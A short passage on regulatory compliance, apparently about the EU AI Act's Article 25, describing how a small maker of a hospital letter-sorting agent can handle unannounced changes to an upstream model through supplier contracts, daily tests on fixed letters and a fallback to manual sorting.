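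The maker can partly solve the timing problem by writing contracts that require notice of changes and access to the old version during testing. These terms could go in the written agreements that Article 25 requires with suppliers, although a small maker may have little power to negotiate with a large model provider. For changes that arrive without notice, the plan can only specify the response. For example, the agent could sort a fixed set of test letters every morning, using live lookups for test patients, and the hospital could return to manual sorting if the results fell outside the agreed limits.
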